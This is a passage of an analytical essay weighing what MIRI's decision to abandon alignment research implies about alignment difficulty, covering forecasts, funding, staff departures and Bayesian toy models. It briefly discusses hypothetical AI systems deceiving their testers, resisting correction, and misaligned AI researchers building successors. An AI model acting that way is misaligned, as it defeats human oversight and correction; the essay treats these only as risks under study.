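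Both men also thought gold was unlikely. One reader who joined the discussion put the chance at 30%, and another found the prediction market at 58% and bet it down to 40%. Yudkowsky did better than Christiano because he was less sure what would happen, which fits his general view that the future of AI is hard to predict. That view is in tension with his near-certainty about how it will end. His usual answer is that a person can know where a rocket will land without being able to predict its path. This is fair if something makes every path lead to the same outcome, but the bet is not evidence about whether anything does.

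### Old forecasts that people read differently

Two further disputes are about what MIRI originally predicted. The first concerns human values. Older writing on AI safety often stressed how hard it would be to specify what people want in a form a machine could use. Language models now answer everyday questions about right and wrong fairly well, and critics say this should have made MIRI more optimistic. MIRI's defenders reply that it always expected a very capable AI to understand human values but not care about them.

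The critics have some evidence about the wider field. One quoted a research paper from outside MIRI that said it can be challenging to specify a goal that captures human preferences, such as avoiding needless side effects. Defenders called such problems a stepping stone to harder ones. The critic asked why it was so hard to find anyone saying so at the time, and whether solving the easier problems wasn't progress anyway.

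If the defenders are right, the models' grasp of human values is not evidence for or against MIRI's view. If the critics are right, MIRI has lost one of its reasons for pessimism without changing its estimate, which would make it look more like the habitual pessimist in the table.

The other dispute is about speed. Shah said he would have made bad predictions if he had relied on his understanding of MIRI's writing. He had taken it to describe an AI that improves itself within days or months, before anyone has built anything remotely comparable. Another reader answered that Yudkowsky's 2008 article on the subject explicitly left the question of speed open and only urged people to prepare for the fastest plausible case. Because informed readers disagree about what MIRI predicted, it can't be given much credit or blame for its views on speed.

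An earlier mistake, about neural networks, is clearer. The MIRI staff member who published the 2018 list agreed that, before the rise of deep learning, Yudkowsky hadn't expected them to be a big deal. He had thought some other kind of AI would reach milestones such as mastering the board game Go. MIRI's staff can also point to successes in their own research, such as logical induction, which they say other researchers were surprised to find possible even in principle. Such results are a good reason to doubt people who call a technical problem impossible, and to doubt MIRI's own pessimism too.

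### *AGI Ruin* four years later

In the spring of 2026, a writer who is not an alignment researcher compared the 43 points of *AGI Ruin* with the AI models that had appeared since. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list but was less impressed than before, and thought Christiano's predictions had held up better. In his 2022 reply, Christiano had expected developers to train AI systems on many short tasks, and those systems to speed up research by working with people before they became dangerous. The reviewer thought this described AI in 2026 quite well.

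The reviewer's main complaint was that Yudkowsky's argument relies too heavily on phrases such as "sufficiently powerful." Almost everyone agrees that an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity would be dangerous if its goals were wrong. They disagree about how much useful safety work AI systems can do before they reach that point, and *AGI Ruin* gives no way to estimate it. The reviewer also noted that current AI agents usually accept a change of instructions mid-task, which many readers of MIRI's corrigibility research would not expect of a capable agent.

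Commenters raised serious objections. Several said Yudkowsky's warnings were about systems much more capable than today's, which may pursue goals more consistently and so resist correction more. One compared the danger to a line that stays flat and then turns sharply upward. Several models in a row could look harmless, and then a slightly more capable one could be able to deceive its testers. If that's right, good behavior so far is weak evidence that Yudkowsky is wrong, but these years don't support his theory either.

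Another argument was about whether developers can make an AI good at safety research without also making it good at dangerous things. Yudkowsky had argued that useful skills readily carry over to unwanted ones. The reviewer thought the evidence was against him, because companies spend billions of dollars training models on particular kinds of tasks, and the models improve most at those. One commenter replied that the largest gains still come from making a model better at everything, and that software engineering, which companies train hardest, is one of the skills that worry MIRI. Shah leaned toward the reviewer's view that the training carries over narrowly, but doubted that companies were training models for the kind of alignment research the commenter had in mind.

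Readers also thought the reviewer had been too generous to Christiano. They pointed to the Olympiad bet, and one reported a recent conversation in which Christiano put the chance of a gradual takeoff at only 40%. He defines a gradual takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The reviewer softened the praise and agreed that one section of the review had attacked a position Yudkowsky didn't hold. AI has also advanced quickly since the spring, so the observation that no sudden jump had yet occurred is already out of date.

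The reassessment gives an outsider reason to lower r, the chance that MIRI's judgment is discerning, but not to near zero. It found few plainly false points in *AGI Ruin*. Mostly, it found that Yudkowsky had made few claims that could be tested over the following four years.

### What would count against MIRI

At least one member of MIRI's staff has accepted that MIRI should lose credibility if its predictions turn out wrong. After the January 2024 update, Wei Dai asked why MIRI rested so much of its public case on the difficulty of alignment. If the next few years brought progress, or something most people couldn't distinguish from progress, he feared MIRI would lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings. Another reader answered that this would be the right outcome if the progress was real, and that people should then trust MIRI less on other subjects too and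 put more trust in the safety organizations that had judged the problem better. A MIRI staff member had already drafted almost the same reply, and wrote that "insofar as we make bad predictions, we should get penalized for it". The staff member added that they would be much less keen on government intervention without the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time.

This is a creditable position, but it leaves open who decides whether progress is real. Yudkowsky has said that our civilization can't tell genuine alignment work from bogus work, and MIRI's staff said they would argue against progress they considered illusory. They may be right. But if MIRI judges each result only after it appears, an outsider can't tell a well-founded objection from a refusal to change its mind. Predictions made in advance would help. Yudkowsky made at least one. In September 2022, he set up a prediction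 market on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers would find inside a language model a useful pattern whose meaning would have been unfamiliar in AI and cognitive science in 2006. According to one of the reviewer's commenters, he bet the probability down to 25%.

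## How much of the decision was about the deadline

A research group may stop work on a problem because the problem is hard or because time is short. A group with 10 years to solve a problem that needs 20 years of work has the same reason to stop as a group with 30 years for a problem that needs 60. Both have half the time they need, though the second problem is three times as hard. MIRI's pivot is evidence about the ratio of work needed to time available. It is only indirect evidence about difficulty, because a short deadline raises that ratio just as a hard problem does.

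To see how much an outsider can learn about a problem's difficulty from a group's decision to stop working on it, suppose the problem is equally likely to need 20 or 60 years of work, and the group is equally likely to have 10 or 30 years left. The group knows how long the work would take and how much time it has, and it stops whenever the work would take longer than that.

| | 10 years left | 30 years left |
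|---|---|---|
| 20 years of work | stops | continues |
| 60 years of work | stops | stops |

The group stops in three of the four cases, and in two of those three it faces the 60-year problem. Learning that the group stopped therefore raises the chance of the 60-year problem from 50% to 67%. If the outsider also knows that the group had 30 years, the chance rises to 100%, because only the harder problem could have made it stop. If the group had 10 years, it would have stopped either way, so the chance stays at 50%. The less time MIRI believed it had, the less an outsider can infer from its pivot about how hard alignment is.

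The example makes the pivot look like stronger evidence than it is, because it assumes the group knows how much work alignment needs, and no real group does. The earlier formula gives a similar result without that assumption, because a short deadline raises b, the baseline chance of a pivot. Suppose MIRI had a 50% chance of pivoting for reasons unrelated to difficulty or time, and a short deadline independently gave it a 60% chance of pivoting. Then b is 80% instead of 50%, and with the earlier figures the pivot raises the probability of the hard hypothesis from 40% to about 43%, instead of about 50%.

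### How much time MIRI thought it had

Time was among MIRI's stated reasons from the start. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 program was moving too slowly, judging its pace against both the difficulty of alignment and the likely arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He added in MIRI's update that the whole field works under a deadline, so people whose work is slow enough should drop it for projects that could still shape the first AGI systems. That argument applies whether alignment is moderately hard or very hard.

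Bourgon's January 2024 update listed three developments that had pushed MIRI toward policymakers and the public, none of which was a result in alignment research. People outside the field had responded better than MIRI expected, prominent AI scientists had begun to speak openly about extinction, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they expected. These staff already thought AGI might come soon, and they now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying version with few or no new algorithms. This may have also affected how hard they thought alignment would be, since AGI built that way would be an opaque neural network, the kind of system MIRI least expected anyone to align.

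In fall 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or fall 2032, and the mean was 14.6 years. One answer of 52 years accounts for much of the gap. MIRI had begun to change course before the poll, so the answers are only a rough guide to what its staff believed when they made the decision.

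Nine years is much shorter than MIRI's estimates of how long alignment would take. Bourgon thought it might take generations, and Yudkowsky said in 2023 that even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough. If alignment were a third as hard as Yudkowsky thinks, 10 to 17 years would still not be enough, so people who expected AGI in nine years would have had much the same reason to give up on research.

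MIRI gave a different main reason for its bleak outlook. Bourgon wrote that people understand far less about aligning very capable systems than they will probably need to, and that most of the field was avoiding the central difficulties. But MIRI's leaders had thought roughly this for years while still putting research first, so this view alone can't explain why their priorities changed in 2023.

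People who think the problem is the ratio of work to time would naturally aim for a halt to AI development, because it adds time when they see no way to reduce the work. Yudkowsky had warned in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that restraint by the biggest developers would only delay the deadline, since weaker ones would catch up. He thought the world would have to stop progress in both computer hardware and software to remove the deadline.

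### Too few people, or too hard a problem

MIRI's two leaders have explained their pessimism differently. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares wrote that he was pessimistic because he didn't expect most people to turn to the neglected hard parts of alignment until it was too late, not because the problem was extraordinarily difficult technically. He compared alignment to mastering a scientific field, which humanity has done many times. He thought it might be somewhat harder than physics because intelligence is more complicated, or somewhat easier because people can observe their own minds. People will probably have to master the subject before they have much experience with generally intelligent machines, which makes it trickier, but he wrote that this was not enough to undermine his hope.

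His complaint is about how much relevant work people do each year. Suppose alignment needs 2,000 researcher-years of the right kind of work. That would take 400 people five years, but it would take 20 people a century. If only 20 are working on it, someone can reasonably doubt they will ever finish in time, even though 2,000 researcher-years is a fifth of the threshold for the hard hypothesis.

Soares doesn't think hiring more people would always solve this. He described a toy model in which alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of those years into five-year pieces and work on them at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, no matter how many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer makes success impossible, even if doing so lets researchers finish all the divisible work. He thinks theoretical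 work is the most likely to be slow in this way, because researchers can build a field around a slightly wrong concept, and replacing that concept can take a new generation.

The hard hypothesis is false in this model, since 1,000 is well below 10,000, but nobody could finish in the nine years given by MIRI's poll. Someone who reasons as Soares does can therefore turn to policy because they expect the field to fail, even if they believe alignment needs a fairly modest amount of work. The 25 years are his illustration, not a measurement, and AI systems might shorten the slow pieces if they can think through in weeks what takes a person years.

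Yudkowsky's pessimism depends less on the deadline. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that human science could solve alignment with 100 years and unlimited retries. He thought the time limit and the need to succeed on the first try with a system that could kill everyone would each be a grave threat to humanity, even without the other. In a short online post, *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands would get* (2023), he wrote that the present civilization would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would have to augment human intelligence first.

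Yudkowsky's claim is mainly about difficulty. If AGI were 40 years away, Soares's 2022 complaint would be much weaker, because the field would have time to grow and take up the neglected problems. Yudkowsky would still expect it to fail. A field of 300 people would put in 9,000 to 15,000 researcher-years over 30 to 50 years, so for a field of that size his claim comes close to the hard hypothesis. The words "no longer" suggest he was once more hopeful, which makes the post more informative to people who already knew he was a pessimist.

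But his reason, that this civilization can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, is more about institutions than the technical problem. If he is right, a field could spend decades rewarding the wrong results even on a problem that a better-organized civilization could manage. An outsider who thinks universities and funders judge research reasonably well should therefore give less weight to his figure of 30 to 50 years.

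Yudkowsky and Soares have since published a joint answer. In If Anyone Builds It's *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they again accept that a hundred years and unlimited retries would probably be enough. But they think even three hundred years of theory would very likely end in a wrong consensus if nobody could test it on a much smarter AI and survive the mistakes. Their example is the belief that the Sun goes around the Earth, which lasted until Galileo saw moons circling Jupiter through a telescope. (They date the rejection of Copernicus's theory to before 500 CE, almost a thousand years before he was born, though their argument doesn't depend on the date.)

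This answer is compatible with Soares's earlier view that alignment is a normal scientific problem. Scientists usually solve such problems by trial and error, and he and Yudkowsky think that method won't be available when it matters most. Whether they are right depends on how much people can learn from weaker systems, and Christiano disagrees with them about that. If Soares and Yudkowsky are right, a longer deadline would help less than the ratio suggests, because researchers still couldn't fail safely. This view fits their support for enhancing human intelligence before anyone attempts alignment.

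An outsider can learn more about how hard MIRI's leaders think alignment is from these statements than from the pivot, because the pivot would have made sense for someone with either Soares's 2022 view or Yudkowsky's 2023 view.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Many forecasters now expect very capable AI sooner than MIRI's staff did in 2023. The most striking change came from the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest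 progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Their biggest reason was a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, largely because of help from AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of an effect that large by November 2026 was less than 4%. They then projected the trend in several ways and got dates for the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

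Outsiders can't fully check the estimate behind this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI was speeding up research there but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

Others besides the AI Futures Project expect very capable AI soon. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three. The blogger thezvi thinks there is slightly less than an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

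Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They mainly disagree about whether AI systems can keep improving AI research with a fixed supply of computing power for long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence that they can. But both think the situation is serious enough to need a plan, whichever of them is right about the dates.

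Recent data give some support to each side. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts assume. In OpenAI's figures, the gap widened between June and October. But in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. AI researchers underestimated progress less than superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

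AI timeline forecasts deserve wide margins because they are so sensitive to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous models had. A few months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November the whole group had shortened its forecasts again.

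### Less time for the same problem

A nearer deadline raises the risk because researchers will have done less work when it arrives. To estimate by how much, suppose the field has already put in 10,000 researcher-years, Dearnaley's middle estimate, and adds 1,000 each year. Suppose also that alignment needs between 10,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, with each tenfold step equally likely, using the even spread from the earlier examples. Under these assumptions, the hard hypothesis is true whatever the deadline.

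| When very capable AI arrives | Years left | Chance of solving alignment first |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027, within the AI Futures Project's range | 1 | 2% |
| 2032, the median in MIRI's poll | 6 | 10% |
| 2040, Erdil's median | 14 | 19% |

The dates are only roughly comparable because they are for different milestones. But someone who changes their forecast from Erdil's date to the end of 2027 should become much more worried, even if they have no new reason to think alignment needs more work.

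The weakest assumption here is that alignment research stays at 1,000 researcher-years a year, because the AI systems that bring the deadline closer could also do some of it. If they did another 9,000 researcher-years' worth in 2027, the chance in the top row would rise from 2% to 15%. Their work only helps if people can trust it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. thezvi has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, but also warns against plans that fail if it arrives later.

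An outsider needs one timeline estimate to interpret the pivot and another to estimate the risk. The first is how much time MIRI thought it had in 2023, because MIRI acted on that belief. A forecast from November 2026 can't change it. The second is how much time is left now. A three-year-old poll of one institute is a poor guide to that, and METR's estimate, the companies' own data and the arguments between forecasters are more direct evidence. MIRI was reacting to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and forecasters in late 2026 have already taken into account those models and everything since. Shortening a current forecast because MIRI pivoted therefore counts the same evidence twice.

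## What MIRI stood to gain or lose by changing course

A group can also change course because it benefits from the change. If MIRI expected to gain money or standing by giving up on research, its decision would be weak evidence about alignment. The decision deserves more trust if MIRI expected to lose them. The December 2020 admission and the 2024 announcement differ in this respect, because in 2020 MIRI was reporting the failure of its largest project and in 2024 it was taking up an opportunity.

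### An admission against interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but make an exception for some statements that seriously harmed the speaker's own interests, because people seldom invent things that will hurt them. Soares's statement that the 2017 program had largely failed looks like this kind of admission. MIRI depends on donations, and a year earlier it had asked donors to help it hire more researchers. It kept the research private, so it could have gone on issuing vague, hopeful reports with little risk that outsiders would contradict them. By admitting the failure, it risked losing donors, staff it had recruited for the program, and standing among other researchers.

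A lot of money was at stake. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, up from a forecast of $6.8 million, largely because of staff relocation and precautions during the pandemic. By December it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also makes grants for AI safety, and about $1.1 million from everyone else. More than two-thirds of the total came from Open Philanthropy, whose advisors had been unimpressed in 2016 by much of MIRI's research. According to the tax data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, MIRI ended the year with net assets of $9.6 million, enough for about 15 months at that rate of spending.

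The immediate risk was smaller than these figures suggest. MIRI wasn't asking donors for money when it gave them the bad news. It held no winter fundraiser, explaining that its research was in transition and that it had already received strong support that year. It later put Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant at about $7.7 million, so more than $3 million was probably still to come. But a funder that large would probably have asked how the program was going, so MIRI may not have been able to hide the failure from its most important donor.

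Five months later, MIRI was richer than it had ever been. MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced that an anonymous investor had given MIRI cryptocurrency, which it sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5.6 million from 2025. Buterin, who invented the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a surprise gift worth $4.4 million. Together, the two gifts were more than two and a half times MIRI's 2020 spending.

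These donations don't show that admitting failure was free of risk, because MIRI couldn't have counted on them at the time. They also don't show that donors rewarded the admission, since both donors had supported MIRI before and cryptocurrency prices had risen enormously in the meantime.

The tax data and, for 2025, MIRI's *Financial Statements* show how its finances changed over the whole period:

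| Year | Contributions and grants | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $4.5 million | $6.1 million | $8.6 million |
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |
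| 2025 | $2.3 million | $7.7 million | $12.4 million |

MIRI ran no fundraisers between 2019 and the end of 2025, and the 2021 figure includes money it had to save for later years, so the drop after 2021 doesn't necessarily mean that donors were reacting to the failure.

On balance, the admission was somewhat against MIRI's interest, so Soares and Yudkowsky probably really had lost hope in the program. It is much weaker evidence that alignment is hard. Soares named three possible causes: poor implementation, a flawed theory, and the difficulty of the problem itself. The last would have embarrassed MIRI the least, since nobody blames a small team for failing at something nearly impossible. Soares could have blamed difficulty alone, but he didn't. His willingness to consider that MIRI was at fault is therefore the most credible part of his statement, and it weakens the case that alignment is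 hard.

### Do people usually quit too late?

Organizational researchers have a different reason to take quitting seriously. They have found that people often stay with a failing project too long, especially one they chose themselves, a tendency called escalation of commitment. In the classic experiment, published in 1976 as *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play an executive dividing $20 million between two parts of a company. Some had chosen which part to fund in an earlier round, and others were told that a predecessor had chosen. Students whose own choice had turned out badly gave the previously funded part about $13 million on average, compared with about $9.4 million from those who had inherited a bad choice and about $9.2 million from those whose own choice had done well.

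Later experiments haven't always reproduced this result, but some evidence from real companies supports it. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to write off bad loans after their senior managers changed. Presumably the new managers found it easier to admit a mistake they hadn't made.

Soares and Yudkowsky, who led MIRI, had put their own time into the 2017 program from the beginning, and they were the ones who gave up on it in 2020. If they were as reluctant to quit as most people, they probably saw strong signs of failure first. But MIRI had changed its main strategy several times before and considers this a virtue, so its leaders may be less likely than most to persist with a failing project.

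Even if MIRI was very reluctant to change course, its decision is stronger evidence about its project than about the alignment problem. Suppose a stubborn institute drops 40% of its failing projects and 2% of its sound ones, while a restless institute drops 90% and 30%. The likelihood ratio in favor of the project having been failing is then 20 when the stubborn institute quits, but only 3 when the restless one does.

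The fallible group from the earlier example always fails if the hard hypothesis is true and fails 90% of the time if it is false. If that group is stubborn, it quits 40% of the time when the hypothesis is true and 36.2% of the time when it is false, so its quitting raises the probability of the hypothesis from 40% to 42.4%. If the group is restless, the probability rises to 41.7%. Proof that the project had failed would raise it to only 42.6%. Escalation of commitment is a good reason to believe Soares that the program failed, but outsiders had little reason to doubt that anyway.

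### What a stopped drug trial reveals

Drug development is one of the few fields with data on why projects end. Phase II trials test whether a drug works in a fairly small number of patients. In *Phase II failures: 2008–2010* (2011), John Arrowsmith counted 108 drug projects that ended at this stage and found a stated reason for 87 of them. Of those 87, 51% ended because the drug didn't work well enough, 19% because it wasn't safe enough, and 29% for strategic reasons, such as a change in the company's priorities. Anyone who assumed that each of these 87 drugs had failed a scientific test would therefore have been wrong nearly three times in ten.

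The reasons sponsors give for stopping clinical trials early seem to be informative. Olesya Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* (2024), used software to sort the explanations sponsors gave for stopping 28,561 trials early. They then compared the explanations with genetic evidence on whether each drug was aimed at the right target. Trials were more likely to stop for lack of efficacy when that evidence was weak, which supports the explanations without relying on trust in the sponsors.

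Nobody can run a check like that on MIRI, because it did not publish the 2017 program. MIRI also had no equivalent of a trial's endpoint, the result investigators decide in advance to measure. Even a drug that clearly fails its trial shows only that one compound didn't work under the conditions tested, not that the disease is incurable.

The comparison is most useful for telling MIRI's two decisions apart. In 2020 MIRI stopped a program because the work was going badly, like a drug trial stopped for lack of efficacy, except that MIRI had no measured result. In 2023 it changed its priorities partly because something else had begun to look more promising, as a drug company might move its money to a better market.

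### A better audience in 2023

MIRI preferred policy because it had become less hopeful about technical solutions and, after a warmer reception than it had expected, more hopeful about communication. Yudkowsky's article had been the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

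The second reason could have produced the pivot on its own. An organization that wants to prevent a catastrophe can compare its options like this:

expected value of an option = chance that MIRI's effort makes the difference × value of preventing the catastrophe

The value of preventing the catastrophe is the same for research and for policy, so only the chances matter. The figures here are invented, but they are small because MIRI itself thought every available plan was unlikely to work:

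| Situation | Research | Policy and communication | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 0.10% | 0.05% | Research |
| The public listens, and alignment looks no harder | 0.10% | 0.20% | Policy |
| Alignment looks harder, and the public doesn't listen | 0.04% | 0.05% | Policy |

An outsider sees only that MIRI switched, which either change would explain. When both chances are this small, a very small shift can also reverse their order. In the second row, MIRI's chance of making a difference through policy rises by only 0.15 percentage points.

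Good news about alignment could even have had the same effect. If AI companies and universities hired many more alignment researchers, alignment would become more likely to succeed, but MIRI's own research would matter less because others might do the same work. The research column could then fall from 0.10% to 0.04%.

A more receptive public also raises b, the baseline pivot chance. In the example from the discussion of MIRI's deadline, b was 80%, and the pivot raised the probability of the hard hypothesis from 40% to about 43%. If the public's receptiveness independently gave MIRI a 50% chance of pivoting, b would rise to 90%, and the pivot would raise the probability only to about 41%.

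The audience's response may have depended partly on how hard alignment is. Scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton may have spoken out in part because the problem looked difficult to them. But an outsider can listen to Hinton directly, so there is no need to infer his opinion from what MIRI did next.

MIRI could have paid for at least two more years of research, so lack of money didn't force it to stop. At the end of 2022 it had $23.8 million, more than four times what it had spent that year, though the anonymous donor had reserved roughly $10.6 million of that for 2023 to 2025.

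The staff member who dissented in the 2024 update thought MIRI would be most useful if research stayed central. They wanted MIRI to hire more people for experimental work and to do research that supports regulation, such as working out how safety standards could use measurements correctly. They also thought MIRI should make its case to government scientific advisors, regulators and decision-makers in AI companies using technical evidence, instead of making philosophical arguments to the public. They expected this to achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

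In the table's terms, the dissenter inside MIRI gave research a higher figure and public campaigning a lower one, but didn't call alignment any easier. This suggests that the decision depended heavily on judgments about politics and MIRI's own strengths. MIRI partly took the dissenter's advice, since its Technical Governance Team now does research in support of regulation.

### What the campaign depends on

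Once MIRI began campaigning for a global halt, it had a new reason to keep believing that nobody will solve alignment in time. If it came to think that researchers were on course to succeed, both the case for the halt and the book would lose their main support. This can't explain MIRI's 2023 pivot, because the campaign didn't exist yet, but it does affect how much weight an outsider should give to what MIRI has said since.

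Under its new strategy, MIRI's contributions in 2024 were the lowest since at least 2010. At the end of that year, MIRI said it didn't know whether the people who had funded its alignment research would also pay for communication and policy. Its first fundraiser in six years, in December 2025, had a target of $6 million. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), the fundraiser brought in $1.8 million from about 350 donors and another $1.6 million in matching funds from SFF. More than half of the donors were new, and they gave 38% of the $1.8 million.

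Early in 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main funder of Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI $10 million. An anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. MIRI reported that all this support had roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI took a financial risk when it pivoted, but it now has much more to lose if it changes its mind.

MIRI's spending has changed with its priorities. In 2024 it spent $3.2 million on research and $1.8 million on outreach. In 2025, the year the book came out, it spent $1.8 million on research and $3.8 million on outreach, and its advertising bill rose from $250 to $350,309. These totals understate the shift away from alignment research, because MIRI counts most of its governance work as research.

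The leaders' pay has also risen. Yudkowsky earned $188,233 in 2022, $573,477 in 2023 and $599,970 in 2024, according to ProPublica, and Soares's pay rose from $166,575 to $236,614 between 2022 and 2024. Critics have argued that both men would lose their jobs if they announced that the risk was low. Defenders reply that AI companies pay as much or more for comparable experience. Yudkowsky has also said that a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, separately from MIRI, partly so that he would feel freer to say what he thinks or change his mind. He held much the same views when he earned far less, so his salary doesn't explain them well, though it may make them harder to give up.

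Book income is a weaker motive. Sales and royalties brought MIRI $377,593 in 2025, about a tenth of what it spent on outreach. Soares and Yudkowsky explain in *What are your incentives and conflicts of interest, as authors?* that their whole advance went toward publicity and that royalties go to MIRI to repay its investment in the book. They would share in profits only after that, and they don't expect any. But they acknowledge that the book may bring in donations, which pay their salaries.

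Reputation is probably a stronger pressure than money. It is much harder to retreat from a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* than from an unpublished research program. The students in Staw's experiment put the most money into bad choices they had made themselves, and MIRI's leaders have made a very public choice. If escalation of commitment is a reason to trust their decision to quit research, it is also a reason to expect them to continue the campaign too long.

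### Who left, and whom MIRI talks to

Changes in staff can make an organization look more certain even if nobody in it has changed their mind. The agent foundations team left MIRI in June 2024. MIRI said its leaders had considered giving the researchers a new focus, or letting them work as an independent group with separate funding under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided that parting ways made the most sense.

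In a discussion of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), one reader was surprised that MIRI wouldn't support research that could use the time gained by a halt, since the reader saw gaining time as the purpose of a halt. A MIRI staff member answered that the leaders together didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep paying for it, but was glad the work existed. MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to sponsoring more. Another reader had drafted an open letter against the decision, but after talking with the agent foundations team concluded that its members would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than working for an organization with little hope in their work.

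Working independently turned out to be difficult. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of work for a little over a month and had not yet secured funding. The decision process and then applying for grants and jobs had taken up much of his research time that year. Some of the team's supporters set up a new organization to seek funding for several former members, but it received only small amounts.

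The departures matter for anyone who treats MIRI's opinion as evidence. Suppose 8 of an institute's 20 employees think theoretical research is the best hope, and 6 of those 8 leave. The share who think so falls from 40% to 14%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the problem. A survey of MIRI's staff today would probably show less faith in theoretical research than one in 2022, and part of the difference would be due to changes in who works there.

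The new strategy also changes which critics MIRI hears from. In the same discussion, one reader urged it to spend more time on informed skeptics, since the best hope for everyone is that its argument contains a mistake. Another wanted it to focus on policymakers and national security officials who had not yet made up their minds. The second reader's advice suits a campaign, because undecided officials are easier to persuade than skeptics and have more power to act. But they are less likely than researchers to notice a technical error, so if MIRI follows this advice, it will probably find its mistakes more slowly.

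### MIRI's answer

Soares and Yudkowsky reply that they say what they believe and would be overjoyed to be wrong, because they could then retire or earn more elsewhere. They point out that they have reversed themselves before. They also object to judging the question by motives. Companies want to sell products, nonprofits want donations and academics may be out of touch, they argue, so a person who looks only at motives can dismiss anyone. Since a biased person can still be right, they think people should examine the arguments themselves.

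MIRI's record gives some support to the claim that its leaders are sincere. They admitted a failure they could have obscured, and they took up an unpopular cause before they knew whether anyone would fund it. But sincere people can be slow to notice evidence against a position their work and reputation depend on.

Soares and Yudkowsky are right that motives can't show whether an argument is sound. But motives matter when someone relies on a speaker's word or conduct instead of checking the argument, as people do when they raise their estimate of AI risk because MIRI pivoted. If a biased person says it is raining, that is no reason to think it's sunny, but it is a weaker reason to take an umbrella than the same claim from someone with nothing to gain.

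## What AI models and other researchers have shown since

People rely on someone else's word mostly when they can't check for themselves. Suppose a doctor presses on a sore wrist and suspects a fracture, and this doctor suspects one in 80% of broken wrists and 40% of sound ones. If 30% of such wrists are broken, the doctor's suspicion raises the chance of a fracture by 16 points, to 46%. Then an X-ray shows a break, and X-rays show one in 98% of broken wrists and 1% of sound ones. The X-ray alone would put the chance at 97.7%, and the doctor's suspicion raises that by only about one point, to 98.8%.

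If the doctor had formed the hunch just by glancing at the same X-ray, it would add nothing at all. Statisticians call this screening off:

chance of a fracture given the X-ray and the hunch = chance of a fracture given the X-ray

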